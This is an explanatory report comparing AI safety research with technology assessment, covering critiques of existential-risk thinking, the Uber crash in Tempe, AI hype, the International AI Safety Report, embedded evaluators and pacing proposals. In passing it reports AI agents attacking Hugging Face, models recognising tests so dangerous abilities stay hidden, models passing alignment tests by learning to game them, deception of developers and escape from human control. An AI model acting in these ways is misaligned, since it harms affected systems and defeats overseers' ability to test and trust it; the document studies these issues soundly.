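Some existential risk researchers had also asked for the public to have a say. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, of a similar centre in Cambridge, wrote *Democratising Risk*, a long criticism of their own field. They argued that a small and unusual group had chosen which risks and values count. Other critics say that AI safety studied models and neglected the organisations around them, that its warnings drew money into building the technology, and that it designed few institutions able to act on a warning.

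### Whose idea of a catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's early papers, which shaped most later work on existential risk, define existential catastrophe to include humanity never reaching "technological maturity", roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years but invented little, this definition would put their future in the same class as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

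They say this makes sense only to someone who believes that technology can turn people into beings with better lives than ours, that a world is better the more total well-being it contains, and that we should usually choose what to do now by its effects on the distant future. They call this combination the techno-utopian approach and doubt that many people share it. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men.

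Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular belief may be true, but they object to relying on one unusual view when the consequences affect everyone else. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, considered AI the largest source of existential risk this century and acknowledged that slowing it down could help. Yet his book *The Precipice* recommended research on aligned general AI and did not call for a moratorium or for surveys of what citizens wanted. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, then gave similar advice to British policymakers. Someone who saw no need for general AI would have less reason to accept the risk of building it.

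Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. Bostrom conjectured that unless technological development stops, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability. Other researchers argued that military and economic competition would force states to build anything that gave them a strong advantage. Many effective altruists thought that trying to control technology was a poor use of money. These arguments led people to ask which technologies should come first, but seldom whether to build them at all.

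During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of weather modification, and research on it seems to have dwindled. This counterexample shows that states can give up a technology, but armies had much less to gain from controlling rain than companies have from AI.

Finally, Cremer and Kemp argue that a field convinced of its own importance may recommend something dangerous. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom discussed a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones so that the police can stop anyone from making a weapon that could destroy civilisation. An aspiring dictator could misuse such a system. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to consider such proposals first. They also want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from which futures are worth having.

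Researchers on existential risk have answers to some of this. Some suggest weighing several moral theories by how likely each is to be right. Cremer and Kemp reply that the theory that adds up well-being usually determines the result anyway, because it gives enormous weight to future populations. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what it wants, but people need to know what they are protecting before they can tell which dangers to remove.

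That objection is good when the danger is stagnation, but it hardly applies to extinction, which Cremer and Kemp agree almost everyone wants to avoid. AI safety's central worry therefore doesn't depend on techno-utopian values. The objection is much stronger when the question is how much danger to accept in return for the benefits of AI, because the answer depends on values. The charge of determinism fits Eliezer Yudkowsky no better here than it did when AlgorithmWatch made it.

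Who takes part also affects which dangers anyone notices. Before the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, the British government was recruiting mainly technical experts to work on AI safety. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger objected to this in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They pointed out that car engineers had once designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, so women died in crashes at much higher rates.

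By 2026 critics were directing the charge more at companies than at philosophers. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable is based on society's values. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects that AI companies decide what is tolerable themselves, in the safety frameworks they write for their own models. Meta, for example, promises to go ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable.

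Knowing about technology assessment would probably have made some difference. The Danish Board of Technology had been holding consensus conferences with panels of citizens since 1987, so a method already existed, and one conference would have cost little compared with what Open Philanthropy was spending on technical safety by 2017. Citizens have often been more cautious than experts about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A panel on general AI might have presented politicians with the option of not building it years before the open letter of 2023, though the companies could have ignored the panel.

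### A death in Tempe

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which helped make the subject respectable in computer science, defines an accident as harmful behavior that a system's designer did not intend or expect. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the 2016 paper's problems to real cases.

They chose Netflix as their example of harmful side effects. It released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. Customers lost their privacy without any algorithm malfunctioning, and the company stood to gain. They chose IBM's Watson to show the difficulty of supervising a system with little human effort. A Houston cancer hospital spent $62 million on Watson over five years. Privacy laws kept patients' records out of reach, so Watson's advice came from guidelines and journal articles, and no doctor trusted it enough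 to use it on a patient.

Their most detailed case concerned safe exploration, the problem of letting a system learn without causing harm as it learns. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated. The table shows the last seconds before the collision, as recorded in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

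| Seconds before impact | What happened | The earlier decision behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle | Uber had not designed the software for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk |
| 5.2 to 1.2 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so the software failed to predict her path | Uber's software ignored an object's past movements whenever its classification changed |
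| 1.2 | The software registered an emergency and held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator | Uber was worried about false alarms |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded, and the software planned a gentle slowdown | Uber did not allow hard braking if it could only soften a crash |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer | Uber relied on the operator in emergencies |

The car was doing 39 miles an hour when it hit her. Its operator had a clear view and would probably have had time to react, but was streaming a television show on her phone. The operator had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

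Uber had removed several things that might have helped. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than ten miles an hour in the other three.

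Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Its self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, and no manager worked solely on the risks of road testing. Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without first reviewing their safety plans.

Raji and Dobbe call Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause, but the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and blamed the safety culture for several contributing failures. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. This barely weakens Raji and Dobbe's argument. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the errors of both machine and operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" (Transport Topics, *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety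 Culture*) and described the crash as "the last link of a long chain" of decisions (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019).

### Reliable parts, unsafe system

The car reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, and the one-second delay worked as its designers intended. System safety, a discipline that the American engineer Nancy Leveson did much to establish, deals with accidents of this kind. Its practitioners start with a loss they want to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death. They then look for hazards, which are states of the whole system, including its people, that could lead to the loss. Finally, they redesign the system to remove each hazard or add something to control it.

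One hazard in Tempe was that the car was moving at speed while nobody watched the road and nothing else could brake hard. A second operator, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, or a manager who checked the recordings might have removed that hazard, even if the software had still mistaken Herzberg for a vehicle.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied Leveson's lessons to AI. Dobbe then used them in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) to criticise the first *International AI Safety Report*, which he thought confused safety with reliability. A face-recognition program can work perfectly and help a government persecute people. Weather models are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots can respond to the conditions they meet. Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can judge a system's safety without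 knowing where and how people will use it. He suggested using simpler tools where mistakes could be dangerous.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticize AI safety for treating AI as so new that safety must be reinvented. They find the preconditions of past disasters throughout the technology industry, including constant rush and a culture in which nobody reports bad news. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts and rewards for "curmudgeons", colleagues who persistently find fault.

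Part of the reply is that many researchers were already doing ordinary safety work. Kasirzadeh (2025) reports in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that very few of the 383 papers she and a colleague reviewed dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested practical safety techniques. But the review included established safety-engineering journals, so people at FHI or on the forums may not have read the research it covered. Dobbe himself found that the *International AI Safety Report* recommended system safety approaches, though not in its executive summary.

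The critics also have trouble with systems that act on their own. Kroll and colleagues reject the question of risk "from AI", as opposed to risk from the systems and organisations that contain it. The Hugging Face break-in happened partly because OpenAI failed to isolate its agents, and partly because of what the agents did once they could communicate. Someone has to study the agents' behaviour as well.

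People often blame a human operator for the failure of a machine that the operator barely controlled. Singhal argues that people make the opposite mistake with advanced AI, blaming the machine and thereby protecting its makers. Under California's law, a model deceiving its developer counts as a critical safety incident if the deception seriously raises the risk of a catastrophe. The definition excludes tests designed to bring out deception, but otherwise doesn't mention whoever instructed the model or connected it to its tools.

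Safety engineering would have helped AI safety more on this point than technology assessment would have. But a technology assessor would have asked who would operate a self-driving car and under whose rules, questions that lead to the organisation running it. This might have broadened the 2016 research agenda. It would hardly have saved Herzberg, because Uber could have hired a safety manager without any new research.

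### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Some STS scholars study how statements about the future change the present, a subject known as the sociology of expectations. A bold promise attracts investors and researchers, and rivals join in because they fear missing out. Once enough people have committed money and careers, the promise may come true partly because they believed it. A warning can have the same effect, since anyone who says that a machine could take over the world is also saying that it would be extraordinarily powerful.

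Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies this to AI as capable as people. Ordinary hype tends to fade when a product disappoints, but what he calls deep hype concerns a future so distant and loosely defined that people can hardly check claims about it, so money and attention keep coming. He argues that talk of existential risk helps sustain deep hype because it lets investors present an extreme gamble as a duty to future generations.

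His evidence is statements and documents from the people promoting general AI, which he interprets using earlier theory. It shows how they justify themselves, but it can't show that investors would have kept their money without the promise of general AI. Part of that promise has also become easier to check since he wrote, because AI agents complete a growing share of real freelance projects to a professional standard.

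*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) claims that hype encourages some lines of research at the expense of others. It defines hype as any claim about AI's performance or abilities that isn't backed by evidence or rigorous theory. Many early warnings about AI rested on theory alone, so whether they count as hype depends on how rigorous one thinks the theory was.

The founding of the AI companies is the best test of the larger claim. The personal links between people in AI safety and the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are well documented, and Open Philanthropy made its large 2017 grant to OpenAI out of concern about AI risk. So the warnings influenced who founded these companies and what the founders said the companies were for.

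The claim that powerful AI therefore arrived sooner is conjecture. Proving it would require showing that other companies would have taken longer to do the same work. Google, for one, had commercial reasons to invest in AI. By early 2025, as Dobbe notes, Chinese developers had released systems that rivalled the best American ones. These developers came from outside the circle that had founded the three companies, which suggests that fear of AI was not a necessary motive. But they were following an American example, so their success doesn't show how long it would have taken to build such systems without one.

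Safety research itself may have had a similar effect. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), a philosophical paper, assumes that AI threatens humanity's survival and argues that, under certain further assumptions, safety measures are "actively dangerous". For example, if a new technique stops a model from making embarrassing mistakes, its developer can sell the model to more customers and spend the income on a stronger one, whose failures may do more damage. The paper quotes a safety researcher's warning that safety and general ability are often hard to separate. Whether such a technique does more harm than good depends on how much danger it removes and how much it speeds up the developer's work on stronger models, and nobody has measured either for the field as a whole.

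The founders' usual defence was that somebody would build powerful AI anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. This is the determinism that Cremer and Kemp criticised, and acting on it can help make it true. Each careful founder adds a competitor, which gives the next founder more reason to hurry. This resembles the hedging circle that Collingridge found in energy planning.

Knowing this literature probably wouldn't have stopped anyone. Alfred Nordmann recommended studying promises in this way in 2007, three years before DeepMind was founded, and researchers at FHI had read him. A founder who expected a rival to go ahead regardless could have agreed with Nordmann completely and still started the company.

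### Who could act on a warning?

The investigation in Tempe was possible because the United States already had an agency for it, the NTSB, which has existed since 1967. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and people suing for damages can't use its accident reports as evidence, so companies have a reason to cooperate. Uber gave it comprehensive data from the car. AI had no equivalent agency, and for most of its history AI safety put far more effort into the behaviour of machines than into designing such an agency.

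Brundage complained in 2015 that Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies without explaining how. Bostrom's later paper on weapons that could destroy civilisation did discuss policing and world government, but Cremer and Kemp thought he was much too ready to recommend sweeping powers on the basis of thought experiments. The paper gave little help to an official deciding whether to license a company's next model.

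Early researchers in AI governance thought seriously about institutions, which weakens the charge that AI safety neglected them. By 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was advising the British government. In his thesis, Brundage examined how rival developers might come to trust one another and how a company should decide what to publish. But neither centre had the power to inspect a company or halt a project, and Brundage's proposals depended on developers agreeing to them.

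Such powers would also have been hard to win in 2015, when the systems in question did not exist. Safety rules usually follow disasters. Kroll and colleagues recall the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". Even a disaster may not be enough. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and when it reported on the Tempe crash, 20 months after it happened, Arizona had still not started to review applications to test self-driving cars.

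Later proposals are more practical. Kasirzadeh wants an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, so that companies learn from accidents that almost happened. She also suggests "safety science courts", in which people from several disciplines would audit models, repeat developers' tests and publish advice. Singhal shows why outsiders would need some authority of their own. California makes large developers publish and follow safety frameworks, but each developer writes its own.

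Technology assessment's most practical lesson for AI safety might have been about funding, drawn partly from its own failures. The Office of Technology Assessment depended on a single client, Congress, and closed when Congress lost interest. The British balloon experiment showed that a funder can hold up a project by setting conditions for its next phase. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was large enough that it could have asked for a similar condition, such as an outside panel's approval before each major release. That chance would not have lasted, because the leading companies were soon raising sums no charitable donor could match.

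## Which AI safety bodies now do the work of technology assessment?

By late 2026, outside assessors were working inside two of the leading AI companies, though no donor or regulator required this. Governments were testing new AI models before release and sponsoring a regular scientific report on AI risk. Technology assessors had done similar work for decades, but most of the people who set up these newer practices based them on other fields, such as banking and climate science.

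### A report for thirty governments

Shortly before the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called for an expert panel on AI inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarises climate research for governments. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of that summit. Its close resemblance to a study by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is therefore probably a coincidence.

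OTA's own analysts wrote its studies, and a board of politicians voted on whether to release them. More than 30 people from universities, research institutes and think tanks wrote the 2026 AI report. They had full discretion over the text, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, took final responsibility. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, but according to Bengio and colleagues the panel gave only technical feedback. At least on paper, no government could block the report's release the way OTA's board could block a study's.

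Industry took part in the AI report, as it had in OTA's missile defence study. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed drafts, along with civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Critics of AI safety also contributed. Sayash Kapoor, who thinks AI is a normal technology, was one of the writers, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Roel Dobbe, who had accused the first edition of confusing safety with reliability, informally reviewed the second, as did Miles Brundage. But Bengio and colleagues list no parliamentary assessment office among the organisations that reviewed the report.

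OTA did not try to make its experts agree, and neither did Bengio and colleagues in the AI report. Where the experts disagree about the future, the report gives a range of outcomes. By 2030, progress could stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. The second edition also draws on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

Both also avoid recommending policies, but OTA did more to help its readers choose one, by setting out each option's consequences. Bengio and colleagues describe risks and ways of managing them. A legislator can learn from this how well a safeguard works, but not how two versions of a bill would differ in practice. This limitation is hard to avoid because thirty governments have no common bill whose versions could be compared.

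### Testing a model before release

The UK AI Security Institute, which provides part of the report's secretariat, can run its own laboratory tests, which Congress had forbidden OTA to do. It examines the most capable models before companies release them, but its access seems to depend on the companies' goodwill. In a written answer of 3 December, UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore spoke of the institute's "strong relationships" with developers and mentioned no power to compel them.

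David Reed, the MP who had asked the question, wanted to know whether ministers had talked to the United States about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. He also asked about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. Elmore's answer did not address either point.

Constructive technology assessment brings outsiders into the design of a product. By that standard, a test just before release comes late, because the developer has already made most of the important choices. Bengio and colleagues give another reason to start earlier: models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability may not show up in the test.

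### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Both promises came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

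METR, the non-profit that investigated that attack, had already run a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company let METR use the company's most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

Six METR employees then moved into Anthropic's offices in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety-relevant material would help criminals or competitors, so the company lets outsiders see it and report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

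The terms differ a good deal, and the table compares three of the arrangements. It draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), and two of the assessors' own announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

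| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Models during training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected alignment tests |
| What it may publish | Its findings, without a company veto | Public reports, including an account of its own limits | Its findings on released models only |
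| What the company may remove | Non-public information | Covered by OpenAI's general right to redact confidential material | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |

METR's first results show how much redaction matters. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with great uncertainty, that most of this acceleration came from using AI to do the research. The report opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

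METR could also contradict its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but adds that they may plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set. Readers know that the two disagreed, but have to take some of METR's reasons on trust.

Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the redacted material. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December but conceded that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. OTA had met a similar obstacle when the executive branch withheld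 a report on missile defence from Congress, but in Anthropic's case a private non-profit, METR, had seen evidence that the company would not show to elected politicians.

OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any request for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them without redactions.

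Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By 4 December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

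Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should welcome the scheme because OpenAI adopted it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, since the assessors are learning things that no outsider could have learned a year earlier.

SE Gyges makes a more fundamental criticism, that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given them. METR has disclosed the ties, and the November review suggests that they don't stop it from disagreeing in public. The review doesn't answer the point about Anthropic's power to withdraw authority. The comparison with banking fails here because a bank cannot remove its government supervisors.

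Bank examiners also have accounting rules to apply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned during training to pass such tests. If she is right, heavy redaction does more harm than it would in a mature field, since other researchers need to see the evidence to develop better methods.

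Embedded evaluation resembles Erik Fisher's work in an engineering laboratory, but has a much narrower purpose than constructive technology assessment. An evaluator at OpenAI may discover that a model deceives people, but is not assigned to ask whether anyone wants the product or whose job it will change. Users, workers and citizens take no part in these arrangements, whereas in Groningen's traffic workshops it was the engineers who were absent.

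### Asking the public how a model should behave

Anthropic involved the public in a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The company trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write one.

The participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic removed duplicates, looked for statements that appealed to people in different opinion groups, and turned those into principles. About half of the ideas matched the constitution its staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

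Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the other on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and religion, and was about as good at language and mathematics. Both were research models, and the exercise had only a small lasting effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it had added one principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights.

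Anthropic's experiment had more than sixty times as many participants as a Danish consensus conference. The Danish participants heard experts and argued until they agreed, whereas people on Polis vote without replying to each other. A Polis vote therefore records what people already think, while a conference can show what they think after learning about the subject.

The Danes could also object to a technology altogether. Anthropic asked its participants how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to build it or how fast. It did use their answers directly to train a model, whereas the Danish parliament could ignore the Danes' verdict.

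Little of the resemblance comes from technology assessment. Polis came out of experiments in online democracy, and its best-known use was in Taiwan, where the government consulted people on issues such as how to regulate Uber.

### Slowing down enough to correct a mistake

The 2026 proposals to slow AI development resemble David Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Cotra notes that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

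Amodei sets out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

A waiting period could lower what Collingridge called the control cost, the cost of correcting a mistake. Suppose a company needs two months to build each model with the help of the last one, and the first model has a hidden flaw that takes five months to find. Without a wait, the company finishes a second model after two months and a third after four, and the flaw may have spread to both. With a three-month wait before each model starts helping, the company finds the flaw just as it finishes the second model.

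If the flaw took eleven months to find, the company would have built five successors without the wait and two with it. So the wait limits how much there is to undo, but it can't help anyone notice the flaw. That depends on the tests, which Cotra considers immature.

Collingridge would probably have thought the proposals did not go far enough. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and he warned against this kind of heavy, specialised spending. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre loses money for as long as it waits. Pacing changes the timing of the next model but does not remove this financial pressure. Under pacing, developers would also keep building more capable general systems, whereas he would have looked for smaller and more replaceable ones.

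However, the newer proposals handle competition better than his. A law that made every American developer wait would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, although it would not bind developers in China. Today's AI leaders may want such a law because it suits them, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, December 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

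*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) describes a different proposal, from Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman. Companies would agree on a series of limits to AI's abilities and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is much like the stage gate for the SPICE balloon test, except that the SPICE panel relied on its own judgement, whereas OpenAI suggested using a single number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in December that developers could easily game perplexity and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

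Nothing in these proposals suggests that Collingridge influenced them. Their supporters began with a fear of losing control of AI, and came to his question because they could no longer be sure of finding their mistakes in time.

### Ideas that did cross over

The clearest borrowing came from people close to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg presented "differential technology development" as a principle of responsible innovation. They built on Nick Bostrom's idea of delaying technologies that increase risk and bringing forward those that reduce it.

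Sandbrink and his co-authors argued that responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time and overlooked how technologies affect each other. Wind and solar power, for example, can reduce the harm from coal by replacing it. A funder worried about engineered viruses could likewise pay for better outbreak detection before paying for research that makes viruses easier to engineer.

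This partly answers Brundage's complaint that Bostrom never explained how to slow anything down. A funder can change the order in which technologies arrive just by choosing what to pay for first. It also eases the Collingridge dilemma, since a protective technology can still help after the harmful one has spread, as renewable energy does. But someone has to know in advance which technologies are protective. A tool that finds software weaknesses, for example, helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

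NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a weaker connection to technology assessment. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) links this rule to responsible innovation and anticipatory governance. But the rule followed a proposal by a group of computer scientists, so the organisers may have had neither in mind.

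Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed 300 of the statements. A few authors gave detailed examples, such as the use of their method in parole decisions. Others listed only benefits, or wrote that everything would depend on how people used the work. The conference let theorists declare that their papers had no foreseeable consequences for society. Most submissions had a statement of about 100 words, and 9 per cent had none. In a separate survey of 50 researchers, most said they had spent less than two hours on their statements.

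The compulsory NeurIPS statement made thousands of engineers think briefly about the consequences of their research. But they did so after finishing the work, and they didn't have to consult anyone it might harm. The following year NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist.

Google DeepMind came closer to a full technology assessment. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) studied AI systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user, just as the first of them were reaching the market. They cover alignment and misuse, as a safety researcher would, and also manipulation, privacy, jobs, unequal access and the environment. Their approach, which they call "ethical foresight", considers benefits as well as harms, and they insist that the outcome depends on choices people make now. One co-author was Shannon Vallor, the Edinburgh philosopher who had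 criticised the British government for relying on technical experts.

Gabriel and colleagues also identified an "evaluation gap". Developers tested models in isolation, and hardly anyone studied how people behave with an assistant, what many assistants do together, or how assistants change institutions. The lack of research on what many assistants do together turned out to be serious when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

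Most of the authors worked for Google, which sells AI assistants, and no legislature had asked for the study. A parliament's assessor would have had less access to the engineers but more reason to ask whether the company should slow down. Gabriel and colleagues' recommendations to developers and policymakers do not bind anyone, including Google.

| Practice | Nearest older method | Origin | What it covers | What it leaves out |
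|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | OTA study | Independent; inspired by the UN climate panel | Evidence on the abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Comparison of policy options; since 2026, bias, privacy and the environment |
| Government testing institutes | None; OTA could not run laboratories | Independent | Dangerous abilities of new models before release | Social effects; choices made early in development |
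| Embedded evaluators | Constructive and real-time technology assessment | Independent; modelled on bank supervision | Training, internal models and companies' safety claims | Users, workers and citizens; much of the published evidence |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Consensus conference | Independent; drawn from online democracy | How the public wants a model to behave | Expert questioning, discussion, and the choice not to build |
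| Pacing proposals | Collingridge's tests for correctable decisions | Apparently independent | Time to find mistakes before a model helps build the next | Investment that makes stopping costly; smaller alternatives |
| Differential technology development | Responsible innovation | Borrowed openly | The order in which technologies arrive | A reliable way to tell protective technologies from harmful ones |
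| NeurIPS impact statements | Responsible innovation | Related, perhaps indirectly | Researchers' own view of their work's effects | Outside voices; any duty to change the research |
| DeepMind's study of AI assistants | Full technology assessment | Shared ideas and some shared people | Safety and social effects together | An independent client; power over the company |

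## Are parliaments' technology assessors taking up AI safety?

Parliamentary technology assessors have a client outside the AI industry, unlike the Google DeepMind researchers who studied AI assistants. In Germany, the institute that assesses technology for parliament has spent two years studying whether AI could escape human control, though most of what it has published describes other people's arguments about the question. In Washington, a few members of Congress are trying to bring back the technology assessment office that Congress closed in 1995, and AI is one of their main reasons.

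### A project in Karlsruhe

The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) ran its project on uncontrollable AI from 2024 to 2025 with funding from the federal research ministry, not parliament.

ITAS planned to review the literature and then use the review to design a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. The team would then interview experts to check the results and relate them to Germany. A sister project dealt with systemic risks, which affect society as a whole and not just particular people or companies.

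The survey would have brought the assessors closest to AI safety, because they would have asked experts how likely and how serious a loss of control might be. But the project's list of publications includes no results from the survey or the expert interviews. It includes the literature review, a magazine-style interview with a novelist, a paper on systemic risks and several talks, one at a conference in Barcelona about hype.

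ITAS justified studying the danger by arguing that considering people's concerns early would help society accept AI and so help AI succeed economically. A safety researcher would be more likely to start by asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

Reinhard Heil led the project. He was an early reader of Alfred Nordmann's 2007 attack on speculative ethics, and the review he co-wrote quotes Nordmann on how an "if" turns into a "then".

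### An assessor questions a novelist

In March 2024 *TATuP*, the German journal of technology assessment, published *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* ("Artificial intelligence out of control?"), a conversation between Heil and Karl von Wendt. Von Wendt wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in 1988, founded several companies and now writes novels about AI's dangers as Karl Olsberg. He also belongs to an international community of people worried about those dangers.

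Von Wendt complained that hardly anyone in Germany took the subject seriously. Heil objected that technology assessors, the German Ethics Council and campaign groups had studied the risks of AI in depth. He agreed, though, that they had paid less attention to AI that nobody could control.

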